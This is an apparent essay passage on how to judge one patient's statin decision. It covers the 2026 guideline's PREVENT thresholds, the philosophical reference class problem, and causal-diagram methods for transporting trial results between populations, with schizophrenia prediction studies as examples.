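The guideline, published in March 2026, sets its thresholds using PREVENT. Khan and Eaton summarize them in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. Doctors should recommend treatment at a ten-year risk of 5 percent or more, and a statin is reasonable between 3 and 5 percent after a discussion with the patient. Below 3 percent, a statin is still reasonable for people aged 30 to 59 whose LDL ("bad") cholesterol is between 160 and 189 or whose thirty-year risk is at least 10 percent. The previous guideline, from 2018, used the older equations, with thresholds of 7.5 percent for the strong recommendation and 5 percent for the weaker one.

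The man was well above the old threshold for a strong recommendation and is right at the edge of the new one. His doctor may well give the same advice as before, although the estimated benefit has halved. Guideline Central's summary gives two reasons for the lower thresholds. About as many American adults have a risk of at least 3 percent on PREVENT as have at least 5 percent on the older equations, and in trials the benefits of statins exceeded the harms once the event rate reached 3 percent. Only the second reason bears on whether a particular patient should take the drug, and it does so only if a 3 percent risk on PREVENT means the same as a 3 percent event rate in the trials. The first is a reason to expect the number of patients to stay steady.

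A threshold makes sense only with the calculator it was set for, and an advisor who splits the question between workers can easily separate the two. One worker might calculate the risk with PREVENT while another, who hasn't seen that result, looks up the threshold and finds the familiar 7.5 percent. Each answer is correct for some guideline, but from the two together the man would conclude that he is nowhere near needing a statin.

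*Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many people that mismatch would affect. The researchers applied both guidelines to survey data on 24,199 people, who represent about 180 million American adults aged 30 to 79. Switching to PREVENT and keeping the 7.5 percent threshold would remove 10.4 million people from the group who either take a statin or are strongly recommended one. Lowering the threshold to 5 percent would bring 7.4 million of them back, for a net loss of 3.0 million.

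With the weaker recommendation included, the total instead rises by 20.8 million, to 107 million people, or 59 percent of adults in that age range. Most of the increase comes from the new thirty-year rule, which most people between 40 and 59 meet. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) describes a separate analysis that put the increase at nearly 25 million.

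These net figures combine moves in both directions. Among people aged 40 to 75 without cardiovascular disease, Diao and colleagues found that 78 percent stayed in the corresponding risk category, 13.5 percent moved to a lower one and 8.4 percent to a higher one, though their arteries did not change in March 2026. The share of people with a strong recommendation fell most among Black adults, by 4.3 percentage points compared with 1.5 among white adults. Diao and colleagues think this probably happened because the older equations assigned Black patients a higher baseline risk.

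### Where the shortcuts fail

Weisenthal calls the man's full question the treatment problem. The task is to find a rule that assigns a treatment to each set of traits x so that patients end up as well off as possible on average, by their own standards. For one patient it comes down to comparing

E[U | do(statin), x] with E[U | do(no statin), x],

where U, the patient's utility, covers heart attacks, strokes and side effects, each weighted by how much that patient minds it. Doctors use shortcuts instead. One is the split above, and the other skips the trials and treats everyone whose calculated risk is above a cutoff. Weisenthal's example is a guideline from the US Preventive Services Task Force with a cutoff of 10 percent.

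Both shortcuts leave out side effects such as muscle pain, and both can go wrong if the drug's effect varies with age. Suppose, for illustration, that statins prevented 25 percent of events at age 60 but only 10 percent at age 80. An 80-year-old with a risk of 10 percent would then lower it by 1 percentage point, and a 60-year-old with a risk of 5 percent would lower it by 1.25 points. Under a cutoff of 10 percent, only the 80-year-old would get the drug, despite benefiting less.

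The cutoff also leaves no room for preferences. The cardiologist John Mandrola, commenting on a comparison of the two calculators, pointed out that the next patient may look at the same evidence and decide differently. He thinks this shows a gap between population health and patient care, and he doesn't think clinicians need to worry about populations. His view is reasonable for the decision itself, but the evidence the patient looks at is still about a population.

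Weisenthal's last objection is that the man needs to know his baseline risk without a statin, P(y | do(no statin), x), but a calculator estimates P(y | x), the risk among people with his traits, some of whom started taking statins. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (2025) points out that doctors use both calculators to estimate risk without treatment, although their developers did not fully account for statin use during follow-up.

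The study followed nearly 194,000 members of the Kaiser Permanente health system for ten years, according to ReachMD, and divided them into those who took no statin, those who took one at some point and those who took one more than 80 percent of the time. ConsultantLive's *Pooled Cohort Equations Outperform PREVENT in Predicting ASCVD Risk Without Statins* reports that PREVENT's estimates were too low among people who took none. The older equations did better, and in one comparison in Patient Care Online's *Pooled Cohort Equations vs PREVENT*, they predicted a rate of 8.7 percent when the observed rate was 8.3 percent. Among high-risk patients on statins, 9.3 percent had an event, while PREVENT had predicted 12.0 percent and the older equations 16.7 percent.

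The newer calculator may therefore describe today's patients better and still be worse for this man's question. If its estimate already includes some of the benefit of statins, taking 25 percent of that estimate understates how much a statin would lower his risk. But statins can't explain the whole gap between 10 and 5 percent. Even if every man like him had taken a statin from the first day, a drug that prevents a quarter of events would have lowered a true risk of 10 percent only to 7.5. The comparison is also imperfect because patients and doctors chose who took statins, and the people who went ten years without one probably differed from the rest in ways that neither calculator accounts for.

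### The consumptive Englishman

Even a calculator that estimated untreated risk perfectly would have to place the man in some group. The logician John Venn explained the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866): everything has an indefinite number of properties, and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. A University of Kent blog post quotes his example of whether John Smith, an Englishman with consumption (now called tuberculosis), should go to live in Madeira. In Venn's figures, which he admitted were fanciful, nine out of ten Englishmen who live there are worse off for it, but nine out of ten consumptives who live there are better off.

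We can't tell from Venn's two statistics whether moving to Madeira helps or harms consumptive Englishmen. Suppose 1,000 Englishmen and 1,000 consumptives have moved there, and 20 people belong to both groups. By Venn's statistics, 900 of the Englishmen were harmed and 900 of the consumptives benefited. All 20 could have been harmed, if they were among those 900 Englishmen and the 100 consumptives who did not benefit. All 20 could also have benefited, if they were among the other 100 Englishmen and the 900 consumptives who benefited.

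Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, named this the problem of the reference class in 1949. He proposed using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics, and most later writers start from that rule. Direct inference is the step from a frequency in a group to a probability for one of its members. Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, explains Reichenbach's rule with a neighbor's dachshund called Flint. If 5 percent of dogs have fleas, the probability that Flint has fleas is 5 percent, unless there are reliable figures for dachshunds, which would take precedence.

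Doctors follow much the same rule, moving the patient into a narrower group at each step. The 2026 guideline tells them to calculate the patient's risk with PREVENT, then personalize it with facts the equations omit, such as a family history of early heart disease. If the decision is still uncertain, they can order a scan for calcium in the heart's arteries.

The rule gives no answer when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Thorn supposes that 60 percent of small dogs and 40 percent of boarhounds live to twelve. A dachshund is both a small dog and a boarhound, and nobody has figures for dachshunds. Reichenbach advised making no judgment. Thorn thinks it reasonable to conclude that a dachshund's chance of reaching that age is between 40 and 60 percent. That is more useful, but the Madeira example shows that it could be wrong, because small boarhounds might live longer than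 both other small dogs and other boarhounds. The man would be in this position if he had a bad family history and a clear scan, and his doctor had figures for each but not for both together.

Taken literally, the rule also leads to absurd results. The narrowest class that contains the man has only him in it. Its frequency of heart attacks is either 0 or 1, and nobody will know which for ten years. The philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed a revised rule that takes account of how precisely each frequency is known. The figure for a narrower class replaces the figure for a broader one only if the two conflict. They conflict unless the range of values for the broader class lies entirely inside the range for the narrower one. In Thorn's example, 25 percent of Californians have a degree, but the figure for southern Californians is known only to be between 10 and 40 percent. Because 25 percent lies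 inside that range, the figures don't conflict, and 25 percent applies to a southern Californian too.

Kyburg's repair matches sensible medical practice. Suppose a doctor finds records of 20 men who match the person asking in every detail, and 2 of them had heart attacks. That is 10 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 32 percent, so these records give no reason to abandon an estimate of 5 percent from a much larger group. Thorn argues, however, that Kyburg's condition still allows some inferences that it should rule out.

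People can also invent classes to suit a conclusion. The class made up of Flint and all the dachshunds that died before twelve is narrow and has excellent statistics, and almost none of its members live to twelve. Most theories exclude such classes by requiring a class to be natural, but they don't explain what makes it natural. Thorn tries to fill this gap with a test of whether a statistic is relevant. No doctor would use a class like Flint's, but researchers do something uncomfortably similar when they define a subgroup after seeing which patients did well.

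### Is a patient's risk a fact about the patient?

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem of choosing a group arises under every interpretation of probability. If probabilities are frequencies, someone has to choose the group in which to measure them. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan 2023) summarizes the dilemma that arises if they are degrees of belief. On the most permissive view, people may believe anything as long as their probabilities are consistent with each other. Someone could be 99 percent sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, provided they are only 1 percent sure that it won't. Beliefs like that don't need a reference class, but they can't help someone decide whether to take a statin. If evidence has to constrain belief, someone again has to choose which group's evidence to use.

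In 2020, Fuller proposed that doctors should treat a patient's risk as a degree of belief. Fuller thinks they now treat it as a propensity, a physical tendency in the patient, like a die's tendency to land on a certain face. Anyone who examines a die with 100 faces, 3 of them gray, can learn its tendency to land on gray. Epidemiology is more like drawing a ball from an urn with 3 gray balls among 100. The 3 percent describes the urn, since any ball drawn is either gray or not. Heart attacks may not be matters of chance, since they result from fatty deposits that rupture and block an artery. Even if they are, studies of populations don't measure each person's tendency to have one.

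In Fuller's view, 3 percent is how strongly a doctor should expect a heart attack, given the evidence and no other information about the patient. One objection is that a statin is supposed to act on the patient's arteries, not on the doctor's beliefs. Fuller responds by imagining two urns, one for people who take the drug and one for people who don't. Trials establish how the drug changes the mix of balls, so the doctor has a degree of belief for each urn and can compare them. Fuller accepts that both degrees of belief come from facts about a population rather than facts particular to the patient.

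Devanesan replies that this does not resolve the real difficulty. The urn yields a single number because there is only one urn, but a patient from the 3 percent group may also have diabetes, smoke or be an athlete. A rational belief has to fit everything the doctor knows, and usually no study has covered that combination. Devanesan says that if two causes are known to matter and nobody knows how they interact, there is no rational degree of belief. This seems too strong, and it is hard to reconcile with Devanesan's own remark that anyone who has to act needs some degree of belief to act on. A doctor can at least use a range, or check whether the advice would be the same at both ends.

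The rest of the reply is convincing. Calling the number a belief doesn't help this man's doctor choose between 10 and 5 percent. Devanesan thinks progress will come from causal models of how a patient's traits work together to produce the outcome. Neither calculator is a causal model, since both use traits to predict events, whether or not the traits cause them.

In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) argues instead that the reference class problem is not a problem. On this account, every probability is the output of a prediction method, in which someone chooses which features of a situation to record and applies a model that turns them into a number. The actress Angelina Jolie's doctors estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent, presumably from figures for women with the same genetic mutation. Höltgen argues that she was right to call it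 her own risk, as long as she understood that it depended on a model, as every probability does. By the same reasoning, the man's risk is 10 percent on one calculator and 5 percent on the other, and no further fact makes either one his real risk.

What can be better or worse is the method. A set of predictions is calibrated if it adds up to the number of events that occur,

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ,

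where each p is a prediction and each y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For 1,000 men with this man's traits, the older equations predict 100 events and PREVENT predicts 50, and ten years of records would show which is closer. Calibration isn't enough by itself, since a method that gives everyone the overall average also passes. But Höltgen proves that it is what makes probabilities useful for decisions. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs 1 unit of annoyance and getting caught without one costs 3. It is then worth carrying one whenever the chance of rain is above 25 percent. If the forecasts are calibrated, someone who follows this rule all year will do better than with any other cutoff.

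The man, however, will decide about a statin perhaps once or twice. Höltgen writes that for a few grave decisions, such as how to treat breast cancer, we can't hope for predictions to be calibrated on so small a set. A method's good record still gives some reason to trust its next prediction, and it may be sensible to be more cautious than usual. So I think the problem disappears for a health system, which can choose the method that is calibrated on its patients, but not for the man, who cares here only about his own outcome.

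### When two models disagree about many people

Health systems do have a remedy when two calculators conflict. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) separate the problem of one person's probability from the problem of having two models that fit the evidence equally well but often disagree. They show that more data can always reduce the second problem.

A model is consistent with a group if its average prediction for the group is within a small tolerance ε of the actual frequency of the outcome in that group. The procedure below applies when two models are consistent with every group anyone has checked, but their predictions differ by more than ε for at least a fraction ε of people.

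1. Collect everyone about whom the models differ by more than ε.
2. Separate the people for whom the first model gives the higher risk from those for whom the second does. The larger of these groups contains at least a fraction ε/2 of the population.
3. Compare both models with what happened in that group. Their average predictions are more than ε apart, so the actual frequency must be more than ε/2 away from at least one of them. The data have now shown that model to be wrong about a group that nobody had checked before.
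4. Correct it by shifting all its predictions for the group by its average error there, then start again.

Suppose a health system has ten-year records of 10,000 men who took no statin. For 2,000 of them, the older equations predict a risk of 10 percent and PREVENT predicts 5 percent. In the records, 120 of these men, or 6 percent, had an event, so the older equations were 4 percentage points too high and PREVENT was 1 point too low. If the system lowers the older equations' predictions for these men by 4 points, the two estimates become 6 and 5 percent and nearly agree.

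The process can't go on forever, because each correction makes a model more accurate. Roth and Tolbert measure accuracy by the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. Each correction removes an average error of more than ε/2 from at least a fraction ε/2 of people, which lowers the average squared difference by at least (ε/2) × (ε/2)², or ε³/8. Since that average can't fall below zero, the corrections end after on the order of 1/ε³ rounds. By then the models differ by more than ε for at most a fraction ε of people.

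With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and reasonably accurate starting models, Roth and Tolbert's formulas give about 800 rounds and 34,000 records, ignoring constant factors. But the estimates of this man's risk differ by only 5 points. At a tolerance of 2 points, the same formula gives about 840,000 records, which is a lot, though PREVENT's developers had several million.

The man gains little from this. The guarantee covers most people, and he may be among the few for whom the models still give different risks. Even if both models give him the same risk, it may be wrong for him. The 2,000 men assigned a risk of 6 percent might consist of 1,000 with a risk of 2 percent and 1,000 with a risk of 10 percent, separated by a trait that nobody recorded. Both models would then pass every check that the records allow and be wrong about every man in the group. Roth and Tolbert say that their method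 does not solve the problem for individuals.

He can at least find out how much the choice of group matters. The University of Kent post suggests that patients ask which other groups the doctor could have used, what the averages in those groups were, and how much people within each group differ. If the man would take the statin for a benefit of 1.25 points, he can ignore the disagreement between the calculators, because he would also take it for 2.5. If he wants at least 2 points, his decision depends on which calculator is more accurate for men like him who take no statin, and a calcium scan may be worth having before he decides.

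## Will a result from Los Angeles hold in New York?

The two calculators gave the man only his baseline risk. His doctor also needs the size of the statin's effect, and that figure comes from trials in other people, often in another country and another decade. Doctors apply such figures to their own patients every day, usually without saying what would have to be true for the result to hold.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, observe that most writing on this problem lists "threats," or ways that applying a result elsewhere can go wrong, but rarely states the conditions under which applying it would be right. They suspect that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because warnings make them look prudent while assumptions invite criticism.

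Pearl and Bareinboim use two cities to work out when a trial's result holds elsewhere. Researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and estimate a treatment's effect, both overall and for people with each value of some trait. They want to know the effect in New York, where nobody has run a trial. They do have ordinary records of who lives there, who takes the treatment and how they do, and these show that New Yorkers differ from Angelenos on the trait. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the right way to adjust the result depends on what the trait is. It could be age, language skill that is merely correlated with age, or a biological marker that the treatment itself changes.

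### A diagram with the differences marked

A causal diagram consists of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from age to recovery means that age may directly affect recovery. A missing arrow is a stronger claim, because it means there is no direct effect. When the trait is age, the diagram has an arrow from age to treatment, since older people seek treatment more often, and arrows from both age and treatment to the outcome. To diagram a trial instead, researchers delete every arrow that points to the treatment, because they now assign treatment by coin toss.

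Pearl and Bareinboim then add selection nodes, drawn as squares and labeled S, wherever the two cities might differ. A node pointing to age means that one city's residents may be older. A node pointing to the outcome means that people of the same age on the same treatment may do better in one city than in the other. Here too, each missing arrow is an assumption. Anyone who leaves out the node pointing to the outcome assumes that 70-year-olds on the treatment do equally well, on average, in both cities.

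The test for moving an effect checks whether the difference between the cities can reach the outcome:

1. Delete the arrows that point to the treatment.
2. Hold the treatment and some chosen traits fixed.
3. Trace every path from a selection node to the outcome, in whichever direction the arrows point, and check that something blocks it.

A fixed variable blocks a path that runs through it, as age does in S → age → outcome. The exception is a variable where two arrows on the path meet head to head, which blocks the path unless it or something it affects is fixed. If every path is blocked, the effect among people with the chosen traits is the same in both cities.

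### When New Yorkers are older

Suppose the cities differ only in age. Write P for probabilities in Los Angeles and P\* for those in New York, with x for the treatment, y for the outcome and z for age. The aim is to find P\*(y | do(x)), the probability of the outcome if everyone in New York got the treatment. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, give a short derivation, which takes three steps when written out in full:

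P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P\*(y | do(x), z) P\*(z | do(x))

= Σ P\*(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

= Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z),

where Σ means adding up over all ages. The first line splits New Yorkers by age. The second holds because a treatment doesn't change anyone's age. The third swaps New York's age-specific results for those from Los Angeles, which the test allows because fixing age blocks the only path from S to the outcome. The last line contains only things that somebody knows, namely the trial's result at each age and the ages of New Yorkers.

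The same reweighting works for the difference between treatment and no treatment. Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in the young and 2 in the old.

| | Effect | Share of Los Angeles | Share of New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 10 points | 70% | 40% |
| Old | 2 points | 30% | 60% |
| Average effect | | 7.6 points | 5.2 points |

A health commissioner deciding whether New York should pay for the treatment needs the city's average effect, 5.2. An old woman deciding whether to take it needs the effect for her age, 2, whether she lives in New York or Los Angeles, because the number of young people in her city makes no difference to her. If the side effects are as bad for her as losing 4 points of recovery, the benefit outweighs them by either city's average but not by the figure for her age, so an advisor who corrected 7.6 to 5.2 and relied on that would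 still give her the wrong advice.

Reweighting can still help one person when she doesn't know all her own traits. If the effect also depended on a gene she had never been tested for, the best available estimate for her would be the average effect over carriers and non-carriers, weighted by how common the gene is among old New Yorkers rather than among the trial's patients.

Pooling several trials doesn't remove the need for any of this. Pearl complains in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) that the usual ways of combining studies amount to "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas." A plain average of the two cities' results, for example, would be 6.4 points, which is correct for a city where 55 percent of people are young.

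### When an extra trait makes the answer worse

Suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age. Language skill has no effect on the treatment or the outcome, but it tends to rise with age. A larger share of New Yorkers than Angelenos are skilled. Perhaps the two cities have the same mix of ages, and New Yorkers learn the skill younger.

In that case the selection node points to skill, and the path to the outcome is S → skill ← age → outcome. Two arrows meet at skill, so the path is blocked if nobody fixes skill, and the result carries over without any adjustment:

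P\*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x)).

Fixing skill opens the path. The reason is the same as with two coins, where one toss normally gives no information about the other. Once a friend reports that at least one coin landed tails, a head on the first means a tail on the second. Similarly, if someone is skilled, knowing which city she lives in changes the best guess about her age, and age affects how well the treatment works. For people with a given skill z,

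P\*(y | do(x), z) = Σ P(y | do(x), age) P\*(age | z),

where the sum is over ages. This differs from the Los Angeles figure if equally skilled people in the two cities tend to differ in age.

The table uses the same effects as before, 10 points in the young and 2 in the old, with invented figures for skill. The last column is for a New York that has more skilled people because its population is older.

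| | Los Angeles | New York, if people learn younger | New York, if people are older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who are young | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Young people who are skilled | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Old people who are skilled | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| All people who are skilled | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| Average effect among the skilled | 3.6 points | 5.1 points | 2.6 points |
| Average effect among everyone | 6 points | 6 points | 4 points |

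Suppose New Yorkers do learn younger, and a skilled New Yorker asks for advice. If the subquestion is "How well does the treatment work?", the worker reports 6 points from the trial, which is 0.9 too high for skilled New Yorkers. If it is "How well does the treatment work in people with strong language skills?", the worker reports 3.6, which is 1.5 too low. The second answer is further off because skilled Angelenos are mostly old, while a smaller share of skilled New Yorkers are. Yet Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics would seem to favor the second question, because it includes more about her.

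Reweighting the trial's results by skill would also make the commissioner's estimate for New York worse, changing it from 6 points, which is correct, to 5.3. If New York's population is older instead, the correct figure is 4, and neither estimate is right. Pearl and Bareinboim stress that records of treatment, outcome and skill are not enough to tell which situation holds, because nobody recorded age. Choosing the right figure therefore requires knowing why New Yorkers are more skilled.

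Proxies like this are common in medicine. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues, 2019) discusses the painkiller codeine, whose side effects may depend on a gene called CYP2D6. The paper suggests that researchers could adjust for the gene or for ethnicity as a marker of it. Ethnicity would work only if it is related to the gene in the same way in both populations, a condition that did not hold for language skill.

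### When the treatment changes the trait

In the remaining version, the trait is a biological marker, such as cholesterol, that the treatment affects and that in turn affects the outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim, who use the cholesterol example, point out that the two populations may even be the same town at different times. Once a trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, companies rush to sell products that lower it, and the trial's results may no longer hold there.

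Here the selection node points to the marker, because the treatment changes it more in one city than in the other. The derivation starts as before:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P\*(y | do(x), z) P\*(z | do(x))

= Σ P\*(y | do(x), z) P\*(z | x)

= Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z | x),

where z is now the marker. It is no longer possible to replace P\*(z | do(x)) with P\*(z), because the treatment changes z. But if no hidden cause affects both who takes the treatment and what their marker is, researchers can look at New Yorkers who already take the treatment and see how many have each value. That is P\*(z | x). The last step also requires that no hidden cause affects both the marker and the outcome. Otherwise fixing the marker would open a path, as fixing language skill did.

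Suppose that 70 percent of treated people with a normal marker recover, as do 40 percent of treated people with an abnormal marker. Without treatment, the figures are 60 and 30 percent. In Los Angeles, the treatment raises the share of people with a normal marker from 30 to 80 percent, so the recovery rate rises from 39 to 64 percent, a gain of 25 points. In New York, the treatment raises that share from 30 to only 50 percent, so the recovery rate rises from 39 to 55 percent, a gain of 16 points.

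The age formula would give 10 points here whatever the mix of markers, because treated people do 10 points better than untreated people with the same marker. The calculation leaves out the benefit of the treatment making the marker normal. A patient whose marker became normal on the drug could make the same mistake by asking how much the drug helps people with a normal marker.

This version may be more useful as a warning than as a method. Huitfeldt and colleagues knew of no published case where researchers had convincingly argued that they could transport an effect only by adjusting for something the treatment had changed.

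### An HIV trial and the whole country

Researchers have applied the kind of reweighting used in the age version to real trials. *Generalizing Evidence From Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations* (Cole and Stuart, 2010) uses a trial that enrolled 1,156 American adults with HIV in 1996. The trial assigned 577 of them to a then-new combination of drugs (highly active antiretroviral therapy) and 579 to a largely ineffective combination, and followed them for a year. Cole and Stuart wanted to know what the result would have been among all Americans infected with HIV in 2006. They used estimates of that population's make-up from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

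*Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials* gives each participant a weight instead of calculating an effect for each group and averaging those effects. It estimates how likely people with given traits were to be in the trial, and gives more weight to those who were less likely. In the two-city example, each young Angeleno would count as 0.57 of a person (40 divided by 70) and each old one as 2 people (60 divided by 30). The weighted trial then has New York's mix of ages, and its average effect is 5.2 points.

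Cole and Stuart found that the trial's result held for the national population but was "muted by 12%." This modest correction would hardly change the advice to a person with HIV choosing between an effective treatment and a largely ineffective one.

### What has to be true

The 12 percent is correct only if Cole and Stuart measured the traits that affected both who joined the trial and how well the treatment worked, and modeled them correctly. More generally, after adjusting for the recorded traits, the populations must not differ in any unrecorded trait that changes the effect.

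This assumption can fail without any sign of it in the trial. Suppose the 2-point effect among old Angelenos is the average of 6 points in the half who carry some gene and −2 in the half who don't. If only a quarter of old New Yorkers carry the gene, their average effect is 0. The trial's figure is still accurate for old Angelenos, and a larger trial in Los Angeles would only confirm it. A person who knew she lacked the gene would want the −2 rather than either city's average.

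Huitfeldt and colleagues object that selection diagrams require even more than this, because researchers must account for every cause of the outcome that differs between the populations, even those unrelated to the treatment. Huitfeldt and colleagues imagine a trial which finds that homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. If another country has more heart disease for unknown reasons, researchers could not use selection diagrams to conclude that homeopathy has no effect there either. Most people would draw that conclusion anyway, and they would probably be right.

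The diagram is this strict because it covers the full set of outcomes with and without treatment, but a decision may depend only on the difference between them. *Variable selection for transportability* (Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues, 2019) gives an example loosely based on a Finnish trial of a program to prevent cognitive decline. In its invented equations, a gene variant and high blood pressure both affect the risk of decline. But the program lowers that risk by 40 percentage points in people with high blood pressure and by almost nothing in others, whichever variant they have. Researchers need to know only how common high blood pressure is in an American population to predict the difference there. They also need data on the gene variant to predict the risk with or without the program, or the ratio of those two risks.

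We can leave the gene out only if we know that it doesn't alter the difference, and trials are often too small to establish that. Leaving it out also doesn't help an asker much if she needs to know her baseline risk, because the gene affects that risk.

Adding every trait that differs between the populations isn't a good solution either. In simulations, Mehrotra and colleagues found that including traits that differed but didn't affect the outcome made the estimates less precise. Including all the causes of the outcome, whether or not they differed, gave the best results. Even the most visible differences between two cities may therefore not be useful in a subquestion if they don't affect the outcome.

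The formulas also assume that the trial included people like the asker. Every combination of relevant traits found in New York must have had some chance of appearing in the trial, both with the treatment and without it. If the Los Angeles trial had enrolled only young people, it would have produced an estimate of 10 points for them and no estimate for the old. The commissioner would then have a result for 40 percent of the city, but an old New Yorker would have none that applied to her unless she trusted a model that extended the trend among younger patients to her age.

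Such gaps are common in HIV trials. *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials* cites findings that trials would have excluded 28 to 68 percent of the HIV-positive women in one cohort. According to *Transporting randomized trial results to estimate counterfactual survival functions in target populations*, several past American trials had relatively few African-American and Hispanic women and few patients over 40.

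Having too few people of some kind in a trial is a milder problem than having none, but weighting can hide it. If 3 percent of the participants are old and 60 percent of the city's residents are, weighting counts each old participant as 20 people. A few patients then largely determine the answer.

### Who draws the diagram?

Using any of these formulas requires first drawing a selection diagram, and it is fair to doubt that anyone can do that for human biology. The three city examples have only a few variables each. A realistic diagram for a 70-year-old with several illnesses would have dozens, and the examples show that moving a single selection node can change the answer. Pearl and Bareinboim accept that drawing a selection diagram requires more knowledge than drawing an ordinary causal diagram, because it includes claims about two populations.

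They reply that anyone who applies a result elsewhere needs this knowledge, whether or not they draw a diagram. A doctor who uses the Los Angeles average in New York has implicitly assumed a diagram in which no difference between the cities affects the outcome. Drawing the diagram lets other people object to that assumption. If researchers are so unsure that they add a selection node to every variable, they can no longer learn anything about New York from the trial. That seems right, since they have no idea what the two cities have in common.

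The philosopher Nancy Cartwright reaches a similar conclusion without diagrams. *Randomised trials in context* summarizes her view that a successful trial is good evidence that the treatment helped some participants, but that the claim that it will help people elsewhere needs further evidence, which the trial can't provide.

The reply establishes that the knowledge is necessary, but not that anyone has it. Bareinboim and Pearl suggest that computer programs that infer causal diagrams from data might help. Such programs could not have settled the question about language skill, however, because nobody had recorded age. Bareinboim and Pearl also provide an algorithm that finds a formula whenever the diagram allows one, though it can't check whether the diagram is correct.

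When researchers are unsure about a number rather than an arrow in the causal diagram, they can try a range of values. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* describes methods for cases where a trial recorded a trait but the target population's records did not. If researchers know only that between 30 and 50 percent of New Yorkers are young, the average effect there is between 4.4 and 6 points, which may be precise enough for the commissioner.

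Such calculations seem rare. *Causal inference methods for combining randomized trials and observational studies* (Colnet, Mayer and colleagues, 2020) cites a review which found that interest in generalizing trial results had grown since 2015 but that few researchers had done it quantitatively. An AI advisor that searches the literature will usually find the Los Angeles figure but no diagram.

### Predictions that stayed in their own trial

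The schizophrenia study that Konigorski and colleagues cite, *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), is a rare direct test of applying a model from one trial to another. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues used five international trials in which patients received either an antipsychotic drug or a placebo. One trial enrolled adults in their first episode of illness, two enrolled adults with chronic illness, one enrolled older adults and one enrolled teenagers. All five used the same symptom scale.

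The researchers had outcomes after four weeks for 1,513 patients and 217 pieces of information about each, including symptoms, psychiatric history, blood tests and whether they got the drug. They trained models to predict which patients would be in remission, meaning their main symptoms were mild or absent. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of remissions and the share of non-remissions that a model predicts correctly. Guessing scores 50 percent.

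| How the researchers tested the models | Average balanced accuracy | Tests clearly better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| On the same patients used to build them | 72% | 5 of 5 |
| On patients held back from the same trial | 60% | 3 of 5 |
| On a different trial | 54% | 3 of 20 |
| Built on four trials, tested on the fifth | 54% | 2 of 5 |

Most of the 18-point drop, from 72 to 54 percent, occurred within the same trial, although people often summarize the result as success within a trial and failure outside it. Twelve points were lost when the models were tested on new patients from that trial, because the models had been partly fitted to chance patterns in their original data, which statisticians call overfitting. Only the last 6 points were lost in moving to another trial. The models did slightly better than chance in a few of the other trials, but these results did not hold consistently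 when the researchers defined improvement differently.

Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations. The patients may have differed too much between trials, although the models failed even between similar ones. The trials may not have collected enough information, or the right information, such as patients' social circumstances. Or the outcomes may have depended on how each trial recruited and treated people. A selection diagram would show this last possibility as a node pointing directly at the outcome, and adjusting for patients' traits could not block that path. A model trained on one trial couldn't learn the effects of such features, because they are the same for everyone in that trial.

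Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, attribute the poor result to using 217 pieces of information with so few patients, because a model can then easily fit noise instead of signal. They obtained 18 placebo-controlled trials from the same archive, including the original five, and used just 33 predictors: the 30 items on the symptom scale, age, sex, and whether the patient got a drug or a placebo. To rule out differences between trials as the cause, they mixed patients from all the trials before splitting them into training and test groups. They then added 184 columns of random numbers, bringing the total to 217. This lowered the average accuracy of Chekroud and colleagues' main type of model from 58 to 54 percent, which was enough to reproduce the poor result.

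With only the 33 useful predictors, a combination of five models scored 60 percent after training on 384 patients and 63 percent after training on 4,384. It scored 68 percent on three trials not used in training, none of which had a placebo group. Hieronymus and colleagues say that this is still far from clinically useful, and that their analysis doesn't rule out that differences between trials contributed to the original failure. But it does make such a failure seem less likely to be inevitable in schizophrenia. A separate study, *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, found that a model built on patients with established schizophrenia gave less accurate probabilities for people in a first episode of psychosis, and overestimated their risk of not recovering.

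All these studies tested predictions of outcomes, not estimates of effects. Among the patients with four-week results in Hieronymus and colleagues' 18 trials, 36 percent of those on a drug were in remission, compared with 31 percent of those on a placebo, so most of the people who recovered on a drug might have recovered without it. The 5-point gap isn't a reliable estimate of the effect, because more of the placebo patients had dropped out. A model could predict remission well just by picking out patients whose symptoms were mild to begin with, but that would not help a patient decide whether to take the drug. Hieronymus and colleagues suspect that their model relied on mild initial symptoms to some extent.

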